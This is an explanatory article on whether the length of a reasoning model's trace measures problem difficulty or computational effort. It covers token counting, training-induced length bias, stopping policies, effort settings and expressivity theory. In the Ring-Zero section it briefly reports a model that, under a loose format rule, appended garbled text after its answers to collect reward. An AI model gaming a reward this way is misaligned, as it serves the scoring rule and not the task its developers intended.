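# Reasoning trace length as a measure of problem difficulty and computational effort

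## What trace length is and what it is taken to show

Trace length is the number of tokens that a reasoning model writes before it gives its final answer. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in 2024, and researchers soon began to use trace length to gauge how hard a problem is, how much computing it took, or how much "thinking" the model did. Trace length is easy to obtain because the software that runs a model usually reports it with every answer. Researchers disagree about whether it measures any of these things, partly because they disagree about what "hard" and "effort" mean.

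### Tokens, reasoning models and traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a few digits or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits the text, and each family of models has its own. To write, the model runs one pass of computation over all the text so far, picks a next token, appends it and starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where S₀ is the user's question, M is one pass of the model and ⊕ means "append". Only the text carries over from one pass to the next, except that modern systems cache intermediate values to save time, all of which the model could recompute from the tokens.

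Unlike an ordinary language model, which starts answering immediately, a reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to first write a long intermediate text called a trace. Alibaba's Qwen models put the trace between a pair of markers, as *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) notes, so a script can separate it from the answer without interpreting either.

The way models are trained explains why their traces are so odd. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) describes the outcome-based reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, and writes several attempts, each a trace followed by a clearly delimited answer. The program checks the answers, and an update to the model's parameters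 makes the attempts with correct answers more likely and the others less likely. The trace isn't scored separately, so a long, meandering attempt with a false step earns the same reward as a clean derivation if its final answer is correct. Some developers have tried scoring the steps as well, but Kambhampati and colleagues think this approach has become less prominent since R1.

### Counting a trace

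When a developer publishes the trace, its length can be counted in tokens using the model's own tokenizer. Tokenizers divide text differently, so comparisons between models mix slightly different units. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently models reason, ran the tokenizers of the mainstream models over the complete outputs of a single reference model and found that the totals differed by at most 10%. Tokenizer differences could therefore explain a 10% gap between two models, but not a threefold one.

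Outsiders cannot count the reasoning tokens of most leading models themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw traces, according to *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. Outsiders see a summary at best, and the only token count they have is the one the company reports. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation explains that the hidden tokens still take up room in the model's context window and that the company bills for them as output.

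Researchers have tried to estimate the length of hidden traces from reported token counts. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) does this for OpenAI's o1-mini, to compare it with open models in Qwen tokens. It counts the visible summary with the Qwen tokenizer and multiplies by the ratio of hidden to visible tokens in OpenAI's report. The method assumes that the hidden text breaks into tokens much as the summary does, which is doubtful if one is full of symbols and the other is prose. It also assumes that every token outside the reported reasoning count belongs to the visible text. A user's test on OpenAI's developer forum, *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, casts some doubt on this second assumption for a later model. The user asked o4-mini to say hello world. The greeting comes to 4 tokens, but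 OpenAI reported 214 completion tokens, 192 of them for reasoning, which leaves 22. The 18 extra tokens would hardly matter in a long answer, but here they would make the estimate more than five times too low.

The 192 is also three times 64. A second forum user, in *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, kept getting reasoning counts of 0, 64 and 128 from GPT-5 and concluded that OpenAI counts in steps of 64. Published data fit this. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025), a study of planning problems, lists five totals of reasoning tokens for o1-mini, from 124,928 to 1,006,272, and all five are multiples of 64. If OpenAI counted token by token, the odds of that would be about one in a billion. OpenAI released o3-mini between o1-mini and o4-mini, and very likely counts its reasoning tokens the same way.

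A step of 64 tokens is only one per cent of a 6,400-token trace. On easy questions, though, it can hide all the variation in length, since traces of 70 and 120 tokens may be reported as the same number. Any study that correlates length with another variable on easy items will have these ties in its data. The step is also not always 64. *AI4Fire* (2026), an evaluation of models on wildfire tasks, reports median reasoning counts between 0 and 55 for GPT-6 Astra, and no set of multiples of 64 has a median of 55.

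A reported count of zero reasoning tokens may be missing data, in which case recording it as a very short trace is an error. In the same evaluation, the Claude models reported a median of zero reasoning tokens, and *AI4Fire* warns that this does not establish that internal reasoning was off. A developer on Microsoft's forum, tomdicarlo (2026), reported in *o3-mini not returning reasoning tokens* that o3-mini returned zero reasoning tokens at every effort setting (the control, with values such as low, medium and high, that changes how long a model tends to reason), while the total number of output tokens rose with the setting.

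The last pitfall is the token cap, the limit at which the software stops generation whether or not the model has finished. *AI4Fire* set its cap at 1,536 tokens. On 61 tool-use items, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 16 tokens of the cap and never reached the answer line; a fallback parser scored three of them correct. The cap stops doing damage once it is high enough. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 items and harmed none. In a separate test, caps of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens gave the same answer on 99.47% of 1,319 items, and mean use rose by only 2.9 tokens with the higher cap.

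If long traces cluster on hard problems, a cap on trace length lowers the average mainly for those problems, so the curve of length against difficulty flattens at the top for reasons unrelated to the model. Discarding the truncated runs makes this worse, since they are the longest ones. Keeping them and marking them wrong makes long traces look less accurate than they would have been without the cap. Statisticians call such data censored, and studies should at least report what share of their runs hit the cap.

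### How length came to stand for effort

*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) tested o1-preview on medical questions and found that a prompt telling the model to spend longer raised both the number of reasoning tokens and the score. Researchers use the term inference-time scaling for the general effect, in which more computation when answering improves the answers without further training. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark on the letters and characters inside tokens, found exceptions when it ran o4-mini at its low and high effort settings. The shorter traces came with clearly worse results on most tasks, but performance barely dropped on two, Keystroke and Safety-mask. On those two, the extra tokens were padding, meaning tokens beyond what the model needed to solve the problem reliably.

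Developers then built the idea into their products. OpenAI says that at higher effort settings the model "thinks more completely", and that its models use fewer tokens for simple tasks while "thinking harder for complex tasks". Older documentation, quoted by a forum user in *How the reasoning_tokens were calculated?*, linked the token count to "the problem's complexity" and gave a range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. These are the vendor's own descriptions, given without data. Pricing also encouraged the idea. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* calls the number of reasoning tokens a good metric for both the computation a task takes and its financial cost, which is true by definition for the financial cost. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, attributes much of the confusion about intermediate tokens to companies charging by output length.

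Psychologists have long used response time as a sign of how demanding a question is, and the length of the trace a model produces before answering looks like a machine equivalent. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation decisions, treats the number of intermediate tokens as a measure of "reasoning effort" and compares it with human response times. It also notes that response time includes reading, attention and finger movement as well as deliberation. Trace length likewise includes extra material, such as restatements of the question or rechecks of a finished answer. Results from such comparisons vary with the task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a match, while *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, finds no general match.

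### Three claims and three kinds of difficulty

People who cite trace length tend to conflate claims that need different evidence. The most modest claim is that traces are longer, on average, for harder problems. Testing it requires comparing trace lengths across problems that have been independently ranked by difficulty.

A stronger claim is that length measures the computation that went into an answer. This is nearly true of total computation, because each token takes one pass through the model and the computation per pass grows only slowly as the text gets longer. But people who make the claim usually want to know how much of that computation helped solve the problem, which the number of passes doesn't measure.

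The boldest claim about trace length is that it shows effort in the human sense, meaning effort that a person can hold back and that tires them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI comes close to this view when he tells Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

A correlation between trace length and difficulty, however strong, doesn't show that the trace does the computation or that the model tries hard, because the model could resemble either of two simple programs. The first prints a dot for every digit in an arithmetic question and then looks up the answer in a table. Its output gets longer as the numbers grow, so length rises with difficulty, but the dots do no arithmetic. The second does long multiplication and prints each partial product. The length of its output follows both the difficulty and the work, but nobody would say that it tried hard.

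"Difficulty" is just as loose a term. It can mean algorithmic work, the number of operations a given algorithm needs. In an example from Kambhampati and colleagues, adding two-digit numbers takes three one-digit additions, and adding four-digit numbers may take seven, including carries. These counts are exact, but a different algorithm for the same problem can give a different count.

Human difficulty is how long people take on a problem or how often they fail it. It can differ from algorithmic work even for simple procedures. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by hand is slow and error-prone, though children learn the method in school and it takes a few hundred elementary steps.

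Difficulty can also be measured by the model's own failure rate. Counting how often a letter appears in a long word takes a person a second or two, but a model that reads tokens instead of letters can get it wrong. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of problems that ask for a mathematical construction, compares this kind of difficulty with output length. For o1-mini and Google's Flash-Thinking, accuracy fell steadily as the output grew, and Flash-Thinking passed 100,000 tokens on some problems. OpenAI's o1 was an exception, with 35% correct at around 40,000 tokens, because the benchmark lets a model resubmit a badly formatted answer, and the second round adds tokens to attempts that end up right.

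Failure rate is the easiest of these measures to obtain but the riskiest to use. A model may keep writing because it cannot find an answer. Trace length and failure rate then rise together regardless of how much work the problem requires, and their correlation reflects how the model behaves when stuck more than the problem itself.

### The case against calling the tokens thoughts

In a position paper first circulated in April 2025 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Kambhampati and colleagues argue that terms such as "thoughts" and "reasoning traces" are wishful, have little evidence behind them, create false confidence, and may lead to fruitless research. They propose "derivational trace" as a neutral term. Their main evidence is that models trained on incorrect or irrelevant traces, paired with correct answers, did as well as models trained on sound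 traces, and sometimes better. If the steps can be wrong without harming the answer, the trace is a poor record of how the model reached it.

Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the training reward depends only on the final answer, so no term in it links trace length to problem difficulty. DeepSeek presented the growth of R1's traces during training as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the training method divides the final reward equally among the tokens, which by itself favours longer sequences. They find it ironic that other groups then shortened the traces and presented that as progress too. They grant that more tokens mean more computation and that length follows difficulty on problems like those in the training data, but report that the link does not hold for other problems.

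Outcome-based training can tie trace length to difficulty even if the reward contains no term linking the two. Suppose each problem has a minimum sufficient length, the shortest trace with which a given model solves it reliably. Shorter attempts will mostly fail, and training will make them less likely. This can push traces up to the minimum, which is higher for harder problems. The reward sets no upper limit, however, since a correct answer after 20,000 tokens receives the same reward as one after 2,000. If so, length should carry some information about difficulty, mixed with padding that the reward does not penalize.

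Levy and colleagues, who cite the position paper, accept that the text is not a faithful explanation, but they think the critics have not explained what the tokens are for. They argue that the tokens are the state of a computation. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds, with only enough time between losses to read the board and add one word. A sensible person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave out most of the mental work between them. The person would need these notes even if an onlooker misread every word.

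A longer trace gives the model more room to compute, because each token adds another interval of computation. But the number of tokens does not determine how much work the model does in each interval. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A process that computes one term per pass writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. Another could compute two terms per pass and write only the second, reaching 42 in three passes instead of six.

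In the conference version of their paper, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest a rival account, in which the trace, and its length, may serve to bring an unfamiliar problem closer to what the model saw in training. If traces store intermediate results, length should grow with the number of steps that depend on one another. If they make a problem more familiar, length should grow with how unfamiliar the problem is, and a long but routine problem could get a short trace. Mazes can be used to test these predictions because the work a search algorithm does on them can be counted, and *Beyond Semantics* found trace length there "largely agnostic" to that work. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to commercial models, since every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine acknowledged that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest products.

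## What decides when a trace ends

A trace ends when the next token happens to be its closing marker. The software draws each token at random, from probabilities that the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary. Call hₜ the probability that the marker comes at position t, given that the trace has lasted that long. A trace has length t if the model passes over the marker t − 1 times and then writes it, so

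P(L = t) = hₜ × (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ₋₁).

Probability theorists call such an L a stopping time, because whether the process stops at t depends only on what has happened up to t. A model's stopping policy is the learned tendency that sets h at each point. Apart from the token cap, anything that changes trace length, such as the problem's difficulty or a habit from training, does so by changing h.

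In the simplest case, the probability h that the trace ends is the same at every token, and the mean length is 1/h. Halving h from 0.001 to 0.0005 doubles the mean from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 and raises the share of traces longer than 5,000 tokens from 0.7% to 8%. A reader could not tell from a page of output which of the two values a model had.

In real traces h is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and much higher at a few points, such as just after the model has stated an answer. Suppose a model reaches its answer at token 800. It then either ends the trace, with probability p, or writes a 200-token check, after which the same choice repeats. With p = 0.5 it makes one check on average, and the mean length is 1,000 tokens. With p = 0.2 it averages four checks and 1,600 tokens, and with p = 0.1 it averages nine checks and 2,600 tokens. The model finds the answer in 800 tokens each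 time, so the rest are unnecessary if that answer was reliably right.

Researchers have shortened traces by changing h while the model writes. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) raises the score of the marker that ends the trace, most strongly when the model's probabilities are sharply concentrated. *ThinkBrake* (2025) inserts the marker as soon as its probability comes close to that of the most likely next token, when a small change in the model's scores would have ended the trace.

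*ESTAR* (2026) describes an ideal stopping rule, which ends the trace once further tokens can no longer change the answer. A token t is a safe stopping point if forcing the trace to close there gives the same answer as the full trace would have. Applying the rule exactly would require simulating many continuations at every step, which takes too much computation during generation. A model has only its learned h, which can close a trace well before or well after the safe point.

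### How training moves the stopping policy

Outcome-based reinforcement learning changes h even though it doesn't score h directly. In the model with constant h, suppose training adjusts only the marker's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability. For an attempt of length L, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to this logit is 1 − hL, or 1 − L/μ, where μ is the mean length. Making an attempt more likely therefore lowers h if the attempt was longer than average and raises h if it was shorter.

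Training weights each attempt by its advantage A, which is its reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same question. The average push on the marker's score is −Cov(A, L)/μ, so traces grow if longer attempts at a question earn more than shorter ones, and shrink if they earn less. If every attempt at a question earns the same reward, the push from that question is zero.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, departs from this scheme in a way that affects length. It samples a group of G attempts at each question and maximizes, leaving out a clipping step that keeps the updates small,

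(1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ Aᵢ log π(oᵢ,ₜ),

where Lᵢ is the length of attempt i and π(oᵢ,ₜ) is the probability that the model gives to its t-th token. Here the advantage Aᵢ is also divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The factor 1/Lᵢ causes the length bias. If 8 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Each token then gets a penalty of 0.001 in a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 in one of 10,000. Likewise, each token in a right attempt of 1,000 tokens gets ten times as much credit as each token in one of 10,000. GRPO therefore favours longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. The arithmetic alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger on average.

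Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It replaces Lᵢ with a constant, such as the token cap. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method on MATH, a set of school competition problems. Traces grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's traces kept growing after that rise slowed. On the five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy.

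This supports the objection by Kambhampati and colleagues that the training method itself may have lengthened R1's traces. The problem is not limited to GRPO. The formula for PPO, an older algorithm, does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined do. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) observed the bias separately, and found that a related method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong attempts than when trained on right attempts alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses gradually get longer but accuracy stays the same.

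A test on larger models gave the opposite result. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a model with a trillion parameters and ran side experiments on one with 104 billion. Summing the loss over tokens without dividing by length, as Dr. GRPO does up to a constant, made traces much longer, while dividing by length kept trace length steady. Tang and colleagues started training with the undivided loss, because an untrained base model writes short answers and they wanted long ones, and later switched to dividing by length to limit it.

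The covariance argument may reconcile these results. An undivided loss should lengthen traces while long attempts succeed more often than short ones, which is plausible for a large base model that starts with short answers. It should shorten them once long attempts mostly fail, which is plausible for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems it often cannot solve. If so, the same loss function can lengthen or shorten traces, and knowing the algorithm isn't enough to predict how long a model's traces will be.

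### Longer traces on questions already solved

Under GRPO, a question that the model always answers correctly produces advantages of zero, so it should not push trace length up or down. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anti-Length Shift* on questions that the model answered correctly in every attempt before training. Average trace length on these questions still rose, in both the training and test sets, and it also rose under supervised fine-tuning. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new round of checking, became more common on both easy and hard questions, though length grew more on the hard ones.

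Wu and colleagues explain the growth as interference. The same parameters serve every question, so training that makes the model continue on hard questions also makes it continue on easy ones. Tang and colleagues found the same growth on simple questions that their model solved at the first attempt, and attributed it to the undivided loss. The undivided loss cannot be the whole cause, because Wu and colleagues also saw growth with the divided loss, but interference accounts for both cases.

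Other findings in *Ring-Zero* also show that traces can be longer than a problem requires. Doubling the response window from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely improved the reward. In another run, a loose format rule rewarded responses that did not end properly, and the model appended garbled text after its answers until the team required a proper ending. Yet the paper uses the number of tokens needed to solve a problem as a proxy for its difficulty, and counts 67.6% of a collection of mathematical problems as solvable within 4,000 tokens.

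### Penalties and distillation

Developers can also put length into the reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the usual method, which combines the task reward R with a length term S, weighted by λ. The simplest S penalizes a response that passes a fixed threshold, such as 4,000 tokens, by either a constant amount or one that grows with the excess. Adding S to R lowered accuracy-based reward at every λ tested, but when the two were multiplied, that reward rose steadily. A likely reason is that under addition a short wrong answer can still gain from being short. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) lists other variants, including penalties that apply only to correct answers and filters that select training attempts by length.

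These methods change trace length substantially. *Leash* (2025), which adjusts the strength of its penalty during training to hold responses near a target length, cut the average response from 16,900 to 6,200 tokens on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. In *ExpThink* (2026), the mean response fell only from about 8,000 to 6,300 tokens over about 55 training steps, while the shortest correct response so far, averaged over questions, fell from about 5,500 to 1,000. *ExpThink* attributes the gap to waste that training could remove, but some of the gap arises because a running minimum can only fall and, after enough attempts, will include a lucky guess.

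Wu and colleagues use a method that keeps the reward unchanged. When every attempt at a question is right, it cuts any attempt longer than the group's mean plus three standard deviations down to that length and scores it again. The cut attempt has usually lost its answer, so it counts as wrong. This affects roughly 0.5% of responses. They compared their method with others, all starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and some of their AIME 2024 results are below.

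| Training applied to the same model | Mean tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,498 | 30.0% |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy (DeepScaleR-Preview) | 9,430 | 40.3% |
| Reward for correct answers under a target length (Laser) | 8,349 | 32.6% |
| Reward for shorter answers within a group (LC-R1) | 8,000 | 22.9% |
| Cutting outliers, 8,000-token training cap | 5,151 | 52.2% |
| Cutting outliers, 4,000-token training cap | 3,342 | 43.1% |

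The problems are identical in every row, yet mean length varies almost fivefold. The untrained model wrote the longest traces and had the second-lowest accuracy. But on the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the 4,000-token cap cut mean length from 10,299 to 2,622 tokens and accuracy from 72.4% to 65.3%, so some of the lost tokens had been useful.

Distillation, which trains one model on text written by another, also teaches the new model when to stop, because the traces in the training text end where the teacher ended them. Developers can influence this by choosing which traces to train on. Tang and colleagues sampled several attempts per question from their own model, kept the shortest correct one, and asked the model to remove whatever it judged redundant. They then trained the original base model on the result. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. After all training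 stages, their model averaged 6,368 tokens on the AIME problems that it and four other models all solved, less than half the average of any of the others.

### Predicting length before the trace starts

If the prompt already shifts h up or down, the model's internal state should carry information about length before it writes anything. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, using models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes inside its layers, at the marker that opens the trace. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict trace length, using nine tenths of the MATH problems for fitting and the rest for testing. Predicted and actual lengths correlated at 0.84 for a distilled R1 model, and above 0.8 for the other models they tried. Prediction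 improved towards the later layers.

To find what the probe was detecting, they averaged the activations at each of MATH's five difficulty levels and subtracted the average for the easiest. The four resulting directions were nearly identical, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and the shift grew with difficulty. Subtracting this direction from the activations shortened the trace and usually lowered accuracy. Adding a small amount of it lengthened the trace and raised average accuracy by between 0.5 and 2.4 points, depending on the model. The length of the final answer stayed the same. The intervention worked largely through h, because adding the direction lowered the score of the closing marker far more than the scores of randomly chosen tokens.

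A correlation of 0.84 means that a linear probe accounts for about 70% of the variation in length across test problems. This is good evidence that the prompt sets much of the stopping policy in advance, but weaker evidence that the model judges difficulty, because the probe would work just as well if the model had learned that certain topics or phrasings come with long traces. MATH problems at different levels differ in topic, wording and difficulty, and the direction comes from those same levels, so it may mix all three.

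Other results in the paper show that traces can be longer than a problem requires. When Sheng and colleagues subtracted the direction on general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark and on the easiest MATH problems, the models wrote far fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. They also altered everyday questions with a published attack designed to make models overthink, and the probe predicted much longer traces for the altered prompts. All their probes were linear and most of their models were from the Qwen family, so it is unclear how far the findings generalize.

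### Effort settings

An effort setting lets a user change the stopping policy without retraining the model. To build theirs, Tang and colleagues sorted their training questions into three tiers of difficulty and gave each tier its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message, and its own limit of 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. Software cut off any response that reached its limit, and a response without an answer earned no reward for correctness, so the model learned to finish within each prompt's limit. Users now set the effort level by choosing the prompt. Across the paper's mathematical benchmarks, the low, medium and high modes averaged 2,353, 8,085 and 20,817 tokens. On AIME 2026 they scored 68.8%, 90.8% and 91.4%, so high effort gained 0.6 points over medium there, while averaging more than two and a half times as many tokens across the benchmarks.

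OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights are public, also have low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. Medium is the default. No setting specifies a target length, so trace length still varies from question to question.

A trace may be shorter under low effort because the model reasons more efficiently, or only because it stops sooner. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) separated these explanations by comparing runs of the same question at the same number of tokens. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a ten-choice test across many subjects. For the 20- and 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss models, they let the low- or medium-effort run finish, then cut the high-effort run at the same length, closed its trace, and recorded which answer letter had the highest probability.

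At the moment the lower-effort run finished, it was ahead by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons. The other run was usually still going at that point, so the lead may not reflect better reasoning per token. Carlon and colleagues therefore also compared all runs at a fixed 512 tokens and split the gap by which runs had finished. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points. Pairs in which both were still running contributed −1.0 to 3.2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero in any of the eight comparisons. Low effort was ahead at 512 tokens mostly because it had finished sooner, and high effort could still be more accurate when it had room to finish.

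Stopping early also left the models with very high confidence in some wrong answers. In 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, the correct option had a probability below one in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the high-effort runs cut off at the same length.

Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that announced a token limit, and its typical trace became 12% to 17% shorter. Raising the announced limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the median GPQA trace only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Accuracy at equal length changed by between −0.9 and 2.0 points, with no consistent direction. An instruction to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer had a larger effect. On MMLU-Pro it cut the median trace from 1,083 to 679 tokens and raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Some of that gain appeared even in pairs of runs where neither had finished,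 so the instruction changed the content of the trace as well as when it ended. By 2,048 tokens the advantage had shrunk to one uncertain point.

These results cover two model families. The main experiments use multiple-choice questions, and most comparisons use three runs per question. The results are still enough to show that trace lengths from different effort settings or prompts shouldn't be pooled as if they measured the same thing.

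### Same problem, different length

Trace length on a fixed problem varies most with the choice of model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) ran 25 models on CogniLoad, a benchmark of logic puzzles in which a series of rules updates the states of several people and the question concerns one of them. Because the puzzles are generated, the work each one requires can be counted as the number of conditions to check plus the number of updates that affect the person in question. Models wrote between 13.7 and 127.0 tokens per unit of work, a ninefold spread. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14,416 tokens and OpenAI's o4-mini 6,232, with almost the same accuracy (75% and 76%). The gap in length would probably be wider without the cap of 32,768 tokens for prompt and output together, which Gemini often hit.

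This wordiness is fairly stable within a model. Kaiser and colleagues ranked 14 open models by tokens per unit of work on four benchmarks: CogniLoad and others covering arithmetic, proofs and constraint puzzles. For these comparisons, they based the unit of work on the length of an efficient model's correct solution. The correlation between rankings from any two benchmarks was between 0.43 and 0.79. Accuracy rankings were mostly less consistent across benchmarks.

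Trace length also varies between open and closed models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, an undated report that uses prices from July 2025, found that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones for the same tasks. The gap was widest on five trivial questions, such as the capital of Australia. Models averaged hundreds of tokens on these, and Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many as the closed models that used the fewest. On mathematics, Magistral used about three times as many. The open model gpt-oss-120b used the fewest tokens of any model on the trivial questions, so openness itself is not the cause. Companies that sell closed models had cut token use from one version to the next, while newer DeepSeek and Qwen versions used more.

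A 2023 AIME problem that asks for the largest of six apple counts, given their sum and two facts about their spacing, shows how the difference arises. DeepSeek's R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268, and both answered 220. The gpt-oss trace drops unnecessary words and formatting and checks its result once or twice. R1's trace spells out every rearrangement and continues for many lines after reaching the answer.

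Familiarity also affects trace length, at least for puzzles. Nous Research gave models standard and altered versions of two well-known puzzles, the Monty Hall problem and one about four people crossing a bridge with one torch. Traces were shortest on the standard versions and much longer on the altered ones. This fits the suggestion by Kambhampati and colleagues that a trace brings an unfamiliar problem closer to the training data, although an altered puzzle may also need more working out. By contrast, changing a constant in two AIME mathematics problems left the token counts almost the same. Nous Research takes this as a sign that the models were computing the answers rather than recalling them, but two pairs of problems provide at most a hint of this.

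The longest puzzle traces came from an impossible version of the bridge problem, because the models tended to try many solutions before giving up. A question with a missing premise should also lead to long traces, because searching can't produce the answer it asks for. Pointing out the flaw takes only a sentence, but a model that doesn't notice it keeps writing until its stopping policy or the token cap ends the trace.

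## How much computation a trace carries

A model runs one pass for every token it writes, so the length of a trace gives a good estimate of the computation used to write it. In each pass, the model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the products, which takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. A dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 32 billion parameters performs about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ for a trace of 10,000 tokens.

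A smaller cost grows with the text. Through a mechanism called attention, the model compares each new position with every earlier one and takes a weighted average of what it stored there. At the t-th token of a trace that follows a prompt of n tokens, it looks back over about n + t positions. Over a trace of T tokens, the total cost comes to about

aT + b(nT + T²/2),

where a is the fixed cost of a token and b is the cost of looking back at one position. Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and works with 5,120 numbers per position in each. Each number takes about four operations, so b is about 1.3 million. The T²/2 term then adds about 10% to the cost of a 10,000-token trace, and it doesn't catch up with the first term until nearly 100,000 tokens. For traces of up to about 10,000 tokens, computation is nearly proportional to length.

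Token count is proportional to computation only within one model. On AIME 2024, the distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 50% more tokens than the 32-billion-parameter version but used about a fourteenth of the computation. Parameter counts can mislead too, because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot convert tokens into operations for closed models whose size is secret.

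Trace length doesn't show how much of the computation contributed to the answer, because a forward pass takes the same amount of computation whether it produces the key intermediate result or the word "the".

### Why some problems need long traces

A single forward pass does many computations in parallel but few in sequence. Each layer can build on the results of the layer below, so a 64-layer model has 64 successive rounds of computation. A longer chain of dependent steps has to continue in the next pass, and the text carries the intermediate result over.

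Suppose a model has to track a ball under one of five cups through a list of swaps. The ball's position after each swap depends on its position after the previous one. If the model writes down every position, each pass has to work out only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved a general version of this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They showed that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can imitate any finite automaton by writing one token per input symbol and one more for the answer. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in (here, which cup hides the ball).

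They then extended the result to Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes one step at a time. A transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine with t tokens. Each token records what changed at one step: the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. To compute the next step, the model adds up the recorded moves to find the current position, finds the last symbol written there, and applies the machine's rule. The trace serves as the machine's memory, like the whiteboard notes Levy and colleagues describe.

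Transformers can do much less without a trace. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results then place them inside TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve at any input length. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that some automata fall outside this class. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a trace that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little. A trace proportional to the input length is enough to simulate any automaton, and one proportional to its square is enough to decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links. If the trace can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

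These proofs build an idealized network by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal assume, for example, that each attention unit gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the others, and that numerical precision increases with the length of the text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes closer to real models by using the ordinary form of attention and low precision. It lets the network grow slowly instead of increasing the precision, and still needs only about one token per step. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions do not imply that models learn to use the extra steps effectively.

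Even in theory, the number of tokens does not equal the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that, up to logarithmic factors, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer with an input of n tokens and a trace of t tokens in about n² + t² steps. The squares arise because each pass looks back over all the earlier text. A problem that takes W steps, with W far larger than n², therefore needs a trace of at least about √W tokens, while the earlier construction, in which a transformer imitates a Turing machine, would use W. For a problem of a million steps, the trace needed is therefore between a thousand and a million tokens, ignoring constants.

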